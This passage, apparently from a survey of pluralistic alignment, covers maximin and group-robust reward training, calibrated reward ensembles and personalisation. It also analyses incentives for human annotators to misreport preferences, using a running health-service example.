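$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,r_i(x)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

With $p = 1$, the score is the average reward. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the Nash product with a disagreement point of 0, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. If the $a_i$ are the groups' population shares, P scores highest at $p = 1$, but R overtakes it once $p$ falls below about 0.8. A mild preference for equality is therefore enough to select R, the plan that maximin picks.

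### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to language models. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses the number of groups and starts a reward model for each.
2. The algorithm sorts annotators into groups and fits the reward models by expectation–maximisation, with each annotator belonging to exactly one group.
3. It measures the average reward that the language model's current responses get from each reward model.
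4. It trains the language model briefly on the lowest of these rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and returns to step 3.

To see how steps 3 and 4 reach a compromise, suppose the health service's system starts out equally likely to recommend each plan. Group B has the lowest expected reward, 5.02, so the first update favours Q. Once group A has the lowest expected reward, the updates favour P instead. The updates towards P and Q largely cancel, but both groups prefer R to an even mix of P and Q, so the system becomes more likely to recommend R.

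In its first experiment, in 2024, the team trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Since a review can be both, the experiment did not test what maximin does when groups want incompatible things.

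In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted only 42%, which is worse than guessing. The team then trained a model with seven billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, first by the first group's tastes and then by the second's.

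| Pair of groups | Maximin | Single reward, groups equally common | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Maximin did better for the minority than the ten-to-one model and no worse for the majority. But the team fitted its two reward models to equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gains only 2 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 50 prompts per test.

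### Later training methods for several groups

Group-robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues also proposed in 2024, trains the language model directly on comparisons. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives its core objective, leaving aside the penalty for diverging from the original model, as

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons, and the group weights $w_g$ sum to 1. During training, the algorithm raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

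A reward model can minimize the worst-group loss without leading to a good outcome. Groups A and B rank the plans in opposite orders, so a reward that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. If nobody makes mistakes, scoring all three plans equally gives the smallest worst-group loss. Training on those scores would not change the system's recommendations, even though both groups would prefer R to an even mix of P and Q.

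In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways of weighting groups when training models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The models predicted how countries, or demographic groups in the United States, answer opinion surveys, and each group's reward measured how close the predictions came to its answers. One method used the average reward for training, and another used the lowest. The third, APPA, gave every group some weight but gave more to those with low rewards so far. A group whose reward was 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, got about 2.7 times as much weight.

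APPA raised the worst-off group's reward by up to 28% compared with averaging. When the models predicted the distribution of answers in each country, APPA also did better for the worst-off group than training on the minimum, on all three models. The problem seems to lie in the training procedure rather than the maximin principle, since no outcome can have a higher minimum than the true maximin solution. Training on one group at a time discards useful information from the other groups' rewards. However, with the smallest model on the American survey, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). All of these results used another model's estimates in place of the groups' true answers.

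Maximin training can also be computationally demanding. *MPO* (2025) points to unstable training, the need for several reward models and the computation required for reinforcement learning. Xiong and Singh reduce the computation by having each group state how much reward would satisfy it, instead of searching for the highest minimum. The algorithm then moves towards outcomes that satisfy every group. In the health example, R meets a demand of 5 from every group, meeting 5.2 requires a lottery, and nothing can meet 5.3. At each step the algorithm maximises an ordinary weighted sum that emphasises the largest shortfalls. A developer who already has a model trained for each objective can compute the result with almost no further training.

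### Comparing how badly groups fare

Maximin requires knowing which group is worst off, which can't be determined from comparisons. Adding 10 to the rewards of A and C made maximin pick Q without changing anyone's answers. Maximin is also sensitive to the size of the rewards, and can give extra influence to people who answer inconsistently, whereas averaging favors those who answer consistently. If B's members answered so carelessly that their fitted rewards were a tenth as large, B would seem badly off under every plan, and the best lottery would pick Q 85% of the time instead of 5%.

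A designer can respond by rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution does. R then wins because it is the only plan that is no group's least favourite. Xiong and Singh instead set the constants so that every reward function gives a known reference system the same average reward. The choice of reference then matters as much as the disagreement point does in bargaining, and if the reference is P, maximin keeps P.

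Maximin also needs more data per person than averaging does. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey of social choice methods that one comparison per person isn't enough for egalitarian rules, because it can't distinguish a group of indifferent people from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

### Small and extreme groups

Suppose 99 of 100 people have group A's weights and one has group B's. Maximin still picks R over P, so 99 people lose 4.5 points each and the other person gains 4.05. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that a single person with a welfare of zero brings both the minimum and the Nash product to zero, whatever happens to everyone else. If that person gets zero from every option, maximin can't choose between the options. A common fix is to break such ties by comparing the welfare of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and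 so on.

A defender of maximin might say that the rule is meant to protect one person from the other 99. This argument is more convincing when that person could lose their health than when they merely hold unusual views. The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made maximin famous, applied it to people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity, not to how well their preferences are satisfied. In the health example, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose values the plan satisfies least, and its members may not be the sickest patients.

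An intermediate value of $p$ makes group size matter again. In the example with 100 people, R beats P only if $p$ is below about −2.6. Another option is to guarantee every group a minimum and then maximise the average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this when deciding which comparisons to spend an annotation budget on. For the three original groups, P would win with a minimum reward of 1, but only R would meet a minimum of 4. The designer has to choose the minimum, but can at least explain it to the people affected.

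Designers can also refuse to count some values. *Position* argues that developers should prioritize a non-negotiable floor of objectives, and accepts that this rules out many of people's actual preferences. That would stop a small group with cruel values from controlling the result, but it gives whoever sets the floor a lot of power. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defines such limits and whether they suppress some populations more than others. It also says that in high-stakes settings, the limits and the aggregation rule may need to be justified through public participation or institutions.

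### Where one group ends and another begins

The result also depends on how the designer groups people. If the health service grouped them by region, and every region had the same mix of A, B and C, each region's average rewards would match the whole population's. Maximin would then pick P, as averaging does, because the regional averages would hide how badly the worst-off people fare.

Finding groups from people's answers avoids this problem but raises the question of how many to look for. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number to two because they had created two kinds of users. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also fixes its clusters in advance and leaves adaptive ones to future work. More groups protect unusual views better, but each reward model then has fewer answers to learn from. Maximin will then tend to select whichever group's reward the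 data happen to underestimate.

### Pairwise calibrated ensembles

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping several reward functions without assigning people to groups. Each function has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, functions with 70% of the weight should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the total weight and the share of people.

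Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, because a fast method would also solve a famously hard ranking problem. An approximate set needs few functions, however. Suppose someone could pick $k$ people at random and use their true reward functions, each with a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers a response, the share among those $k$ people has a variance of

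$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

Some set of $k$ functions must therefore have an average error of at most $1/(4k)$. For eight functions the bound is 0.031, or a typical gap of about 18 percentage points. The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it, since nobody can observe people's true reward functions.

Calibration doesn't identify the actual groups either. The following two populations give the same pairwise results, counting ties as half. In both, 55% prefer R to P, 60% prefer R to Q and 52.5% prefer P to Q.

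| Preferences | Health example | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| P, then R, then Q | 45% | 5% |
| Q, then R, then P | 40% | 0% |
| R first, P and Q tied | 15% | 55% |
| R last, P and Q tied | 0% | 40% |

Nobody in the first population ranks R last, but 40% of the second do. A calibrated set could represent either population, so a designer couldn't safely use it to find the worst-off group. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that telling such populations apart requires richer questions, such as choices among three or more options.

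They also prove a limit on how much removing functions with extreme views can change the calibration. The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot, because the theorem counts a function as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible function, plus a margin. In one of their datasets, on average only 63% of annotators chose the majority's option, so even a function that always sided with the majority would disagree with a random annotator 37% of the time. An outlier would therefore have to disagree more than 74% of the time. Removing outliers also works against the aim of maximin, because an unusual function may represent a minority that needs protection.

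### Testing calibrated ensembles

To build a set of reward models, Halpern and colleagues train the first on vote shares instead of majority labels. Each later model learns from the earlier models' remaining errors, and the algorithm readjusts all the weights after adding it. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from a language model with eight billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 3,217 to 263,256 comparisons, and the largest used ten reward models in place of human annotators.

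On new prompts, two to four models were enough to predict vote shares better than the best possible single reward function that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is easy to beat, though. If 63% of people prefer a response, it predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.14. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 63% directly, so the test doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one ordinary model. The argument for using several is that training a language model on one reward pushes it towards the majority's answer, whatever vote share the reward model predicted.

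The reward models in each set ranked responses differently, but some of the differences were slight. In one example, five models each selected an answer from 100 candidates to the question of whether the Bible is based on facts. All five answers were cautious and neutral, and they varied mainly in tone, length and whether they emphasised spiritual value or historical evidence. Those models had apparently learned to favour different writing styles more than different moral views.

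### Using several reward models

A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function and show users several answers, or merge the answers into one statement. This suits open-ended advice, where seeing the disagreement is useful. The system can also choose the language model that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it can pick one at random so that, over many requests, each view appears roughly in proportion to its weight. Halpern and colleagues recommend random choice especially for creative work, where a single reward tends to produce repetitive results. For highly contested topics, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

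Even a perfectly calibrated set of rewards may not produce calibrated behaviour, because how often a trained model gives each answer also depends on the original model and on how strongly training pushes it towards high rewards.

### Personalised rewards

Personalised systems go further and estimate a reward function for each user. Few users answer enough questions to support a separate model, so developers usually learn a small number of common components from everyone and estimate each user's mix from a few answers. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead personalises by group, judging a response against past rewards from users with similar preferences so that users who tend to give low rewards can still influence training. This method learned faster and reached higher rewards than the standard one.

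A user can also belong to several groups. Brodkey and colleagues keep a separate lottery over responses for each group and combine the lotteries for the user's groups. The amount of data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. In one test, a language model played the role of different people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-off group's distortion was 1.07 with their method, compared with 1.36 with Nash learning.

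The main risk of personalisation is showing people only what they already agree with. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly for this reason, since a user who shares a reward function with many others gets a less tailored view of the world. A small set limits the problem but doesn't remove it if the system always gives users the viewpoint they ask for.

### Decisions that bind everyone

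Separate rewards help most when different people can have different outcomes. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type has a different favourite, which it values at 1, and values the other response at 0. The average reward is ½ if everyone must get the same response or the same lottery between the two, and 1 if each user gets their favourite.

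A health service that must choose one plan can't do this, and neither can a transplant programme with one donor heart and several suitable patients. Matching the reward function to the user doesn't help, because the decision affects every patient and each may favour a different ranking. Choosing a reward function at random produces a decision, but in the health example it gives all three groups a lower expected reward than R. Showing a committee several recommendations may improve its discussion, but the committee still has to decide how much each view counts.

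Sometimes a designer can separate the part of a decision that binds everyone from the part each person can decide for themselves. Each patient in a transplant programme can decide whether to accept a heart, but the order in which hearts are offered has to be set by one rule for all patients. Similarly, a chatbot can choose a poem to suit the user's taste, but instructions for making a weapon affect people who never used the chatbot. Requests for such instructions therefore need a rule that applies to every user and takes those people's interests into account.

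## Incentives to misreport

When one decision must apply to everyone, a group can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by answering falsely. In the health example, P wins if the service averages everyone's weights, but group C likes R best. C's members can answer every comparison as if they cared only about long waits, so that the service learns weights of (0, 1) for them instead of (0.5, 0.5).

| Who reports (0, 1) falsely | Average life-years weight | P | Q | R | Winner |
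|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.565 | 5.65 | 4.35 | 5.28 | P |
| C | 0.49 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 5.25 | R |
| B | 0.525 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 5.26 | R |
| B and C | 0.45 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 5.23 | Q |

Group B has an even better reason to lie. If the others are honest, reporting (0, 1) changes the winner from P to R and raises B's reward from 1 to 5.05. But if B and C both lie, Q wins and C gets 5, no more than it would get from P. C does better to answer honestly if it expects B to lie. The best report depends on what everyone else reports, as in the strategic averaging that Feffer and colleagues studied.

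### Lying under other rules

Other rules have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may gain by misreporting when developers pool their answers, because pooled training follows the Borda count. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank the plans P, R, Q and 45% rank them R, Q, P, so R wins the Borda count. If the 55% all claim to like R least, R's score falls from 0.725 to 0.45, and P wins with 0.55.

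For some populations, rules that always pick a Condorcet winner are no harder to manipulate than Borda, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that they are harder. In the health example, R is the Condorcet winner. If group A's members falsely rank R last, the majority preferences form a cycle, and a maximal lottery picks P 82% of the time, Q 12% and R 6%. A's expected reward rises from 5.5 to about 8.6. Under Borda, the same lie would make Q win, which is the worst outcome for A.

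Maximin can also reward misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two options. The first option scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on the first feature and 0 on the second. One person has weights (1, 0) and the other (0.5, 0.5), so maximin picks the first option. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), their reward from the first option appears to be 0, and maximin picks the second option, which raises their true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

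Ruling out negative weights would block that lie, but B's members could still gain by answering carelessly on purpose, because this would shrink their fitted rewards and maximin favours groups with small ones.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others answer. Suppose a voting rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, people may submit any ranking, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

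People can therefore sometimes gain by lying under Borda, Copeland and every other familiar way of choosing a winner from comparisons. Asking how strongly people feel doesn't help, since they can exaggerate that too. But the theorem doesn't show that people can often gain by lying. In the health example, neither A nor B can gain under Borda by submitting a false ranking.

A reward function ranks all the options, and people who care about the whole ranking can still have reason to misreport their preferences. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that people want the final ranking to agree with theirs on as many pairs of options as possible. Under this assumption, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof with three options. With four or more, no rule that combines rankings into a single ranking, treats voters alike, and respects unanimous preferences is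 strategyproof for every number of voters. A computer search found the proof, and a separate proof-checking program verified it.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying, by comparing the number of pairs of options on which the final ranking agrees with the liar's true ranking before and after the lie. With ten options, the worst-case lie under the Kemeny rule multiplies this number by at least 35. Under Borda the factor has no limit, because the final ranking may agree with the voter's true ranking on no pairs when the voter is honest. A rule that orders options by the worst rank anyone gives them limits the factor to 8.

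Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to reward learning and prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total reward with $k$ people. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. Everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The second choice has a total reward of nearly 100, but a dictator would pick their own favourite, which has a total of about 1. The bound assumes that people's rewards can take any pattern.

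Giving up strategyproofness can also lower the total reward. In another of their examples, a single liar reduces it almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This works because the liar is allowed to report a weight as large as everyone else's combined. Requiring each person's weights to sum to 1 would prevent it.

### Random dictatorship and voting on pairs

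Gibbard later extended the theorem to voting rules that use chance. If such a rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, the only strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and picks their favourite. In the health example, it picks P with probability 45%, Q with 40% and R with 15%. Lying can't help, because a person's answers matter only if that person is drawn, and the rule then picks the favourite they reported.

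The drawback is that the rule never searches for a compromise like R, which all three groups prefer to this lottery. The lottery's average reward is 5.07, slightly less than the 5.09 from picking one of the three plans with equal probability.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated this loss from real comparisons. They measured how much better a system's choices were for people, on average, than a coin toss. Compared with the best possible system, random dictatorship lost 15.7% of this benefit for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for the Moral Machine. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. These figures are based on sums of people's fitted rewards, so people who answered more consistently tend to count for more. In theory the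 loss has no limit, because random dictatorship can follow a large majority's weak preference at the expense of a few people who care a great deal.

More rules are strategyproof if the system only chooses between two options at a time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a separate vote on each pair is strategyproof if people care about their total reward over all the decisions. A vote for the option someone prefers can only make that option more likely, and it doesn't affect any other decision. The result doesn't cover a choice among three plans, or people who care about the combination of decisions, such as those who want each group to get its fair share.

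Even ordinary pooled training is strategyproof in their model if annotators make no mistakes, the system faces the same mix of questions as in training, and it chooses each option with the probability that the reward model predicts. On average, everyone then gets the same reward as if a random annotator answered each question. This doesn't contradict the finding about Borda, which concerns a system that picks the highest-scoring option. Developers usually train systems to favour high rewards strongly, so the incentive to lie will often remain.

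### Medians

If people disagree along only one dimension, the median is strategyproof. In the health example, the median life-years weight is 0.5, so R wins. Group A wants a higher weight, but its report is already above the median, so raising it would change nothing. Reporting a weight below 0.5 would move the median away from what A wants. Hervé Moulin described the general form of such rules in 1980.

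The median also works for people who can only give a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that with an odd number of people, a median rule is the only strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and never picks a range when another would suit everyone better. With an even number, no rule has all three properties.

With more features, taking the median of each weight separately no longer guarantees that people report their weights honestly. Plans X, Y and Z score 10 on life-years, long waits and access respectively, and 0 on everything else. Suppose three people have weights of (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0.15, 0.85, 0). The median weights are 0.15, 0.2 and 0, so Y wins. The first person prefers X and can make it win by reporting (1, 0, 0), which lowers the median weight on long waits to 0.

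Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, the pessimistic median, limits the gain from such lies under an extra assumption. It works as follows:

1. It fits a separate set of weights to each person's answers and finds the range of weights that could plausibly explain them.
2. It works out every set of median weights that these ranges allow.
3. It chooses the behaviour with the highest reward under whichever of those medians is least favourable to it.

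The most anyone can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of answers per person. Quadrupling $n$ halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover everything the system might do, since a lie could push it towards unusual behaviour.

The extra assumption is that the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Only the sign of each median weight then affects the system's choice, and a false report can only push that sign away from what the person wants. But this assumption rules out conflicts like the one in the health example. If a service could raise life-years and priority for long waits independently, it would maximise both, and nobody with non-negative weights would object.

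Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the result approaches the highest average reward as the number of people and answers grows. This relies on the median and mean of people's weights converging, which happens if the weights are spread symmetrically. In the health example, the median would stay at 0.5 and the mean at 0.565 however many people took part in the same proportions.

### Payments

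Another option is to charge people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of training one language model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the developer maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating, for instance by scoring its least favourite responses even lower.

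Their solution adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each group pays the amount by which its participation reduces everyone else's total reward. Suppose the health service did this with 100 patients, and one point of reward was worth one unit of money to each of them. If C answers honestly, it pays nothing, because P would win even without C. If C lies and R wins, A's 45 members lose 4.5 points each and B's 40 members gain 4.05 each, for a net loss of 40.5. C's 15 members would then each pay 2.70 to gain 0.25.

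The team tested this in simulations with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and two groups of different sizes. In one test, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. Groups that exaggerated their size or their differences got a model they liked better, but the payments cancelled the benefit, and honest reporting was best in every case tested.

Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the developer would have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximating the payments with less compute, for example by stopping the extra runs early. Their payments work only for rules that add up rewards, not for the Nash product or maximin.

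Charging companies that share a model may be acceptable, but charging patients is hard to defend. In the health example, each honest member of A would have to pay about 7.10 for P. If the service measured rewards by willingness to pay, richer patients would also have more influence.

A designer can pay annotators for honesty instead. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proposes paying people according to how well their ranking agrees with a randomly chosen person's. People earn the most on average by reporting honestly if their own ranking is their best guess about other people's, as when everyone has a noisy view of the same underlying order. This may not hold when people have different values. For example, a member of A who knows that 55% of people prefer R to P would earn more on average by choosing R.

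### Overstating the fallback

Under bargaining, people can also lie about what they would get without an agreement, because the result depends on it. In the health example, the Nash solution is R if the service must pick a single plan and every group gets 0 without one. Suppose A's members say they could get treatment elsewhere worth 4.5 to them. Their claimed gain is then 5.5 from P but only 1 from R. The Nash product becomes 2.74 for P and 2.45 for R, so P wins. Any claim between about 4.13 and 10 has the same effect.

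B can reply with a false claim of its own. If B says its fallback is worth 2, it will reject P, and R wins again. But if A and B both claim 6, no plan or lottery satisfies them both, so the talks fail and everyone gets 0.

The designer can prevent a party from overstating the value of its fallback by defining the fallback in terms of the same features as the plans. For example, an outcome with no life-years and no priority for long waits has a reward of 0 under every set of weights, so no party can overstate its value. The danger is greatest when the fallback depends on something only the party knows, such as its other options. Groups can still misreport their weights, but their gain may be limited. Lederer cites a result that when a budget is divided among projects people approve of, a lie can at most double someone's utility under the Nash product.

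### Whether people would actually lie

Most annotators don't know how developers will combine their answers, and one person among thousands has almost no effect on the result. If 1,000 people took part in the health example, 78 of C's 150 members would have to lie to change the winner from P to R. Paid annotators also have little reason to care about the result, so careless answers from them are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones.

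The best evidence on the other side comes from recommendation systems. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 750 people used a music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour to influence the algorithms they normally use. Some said they avoided reacting to songs they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

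So ordinary people change their answers when they have a theory about the algorithm and a stake in the result. But these listeners were shaping their own recommendations, which they could influence a lot and which affected nobody else, so the experiment doesn't show that annotators would lie to outvote other people.

Misreporting is more of a concern with small panels and organised groups. The food-donation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used came from 19 people, each of whom had about 5% of the influence and a direct interest in the decisions. An association of patients who have waited a long time would have a strong motive to misreport, and if the health service published its rule, the association could work out which answers would help its members. It would only have to tell them to always choose the plan that gives more priority to long waits.

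The health service couldn't detect this from the comparisons, because someone who honestly cared only about long waits would give the same answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that methods that learn how much to trust each worker, including those that use expectation–maximisation, largely assume that workers report honestly. Inviting patients at random would help more than accepting volunteers, because the association could then influence only the members the service happened to select.
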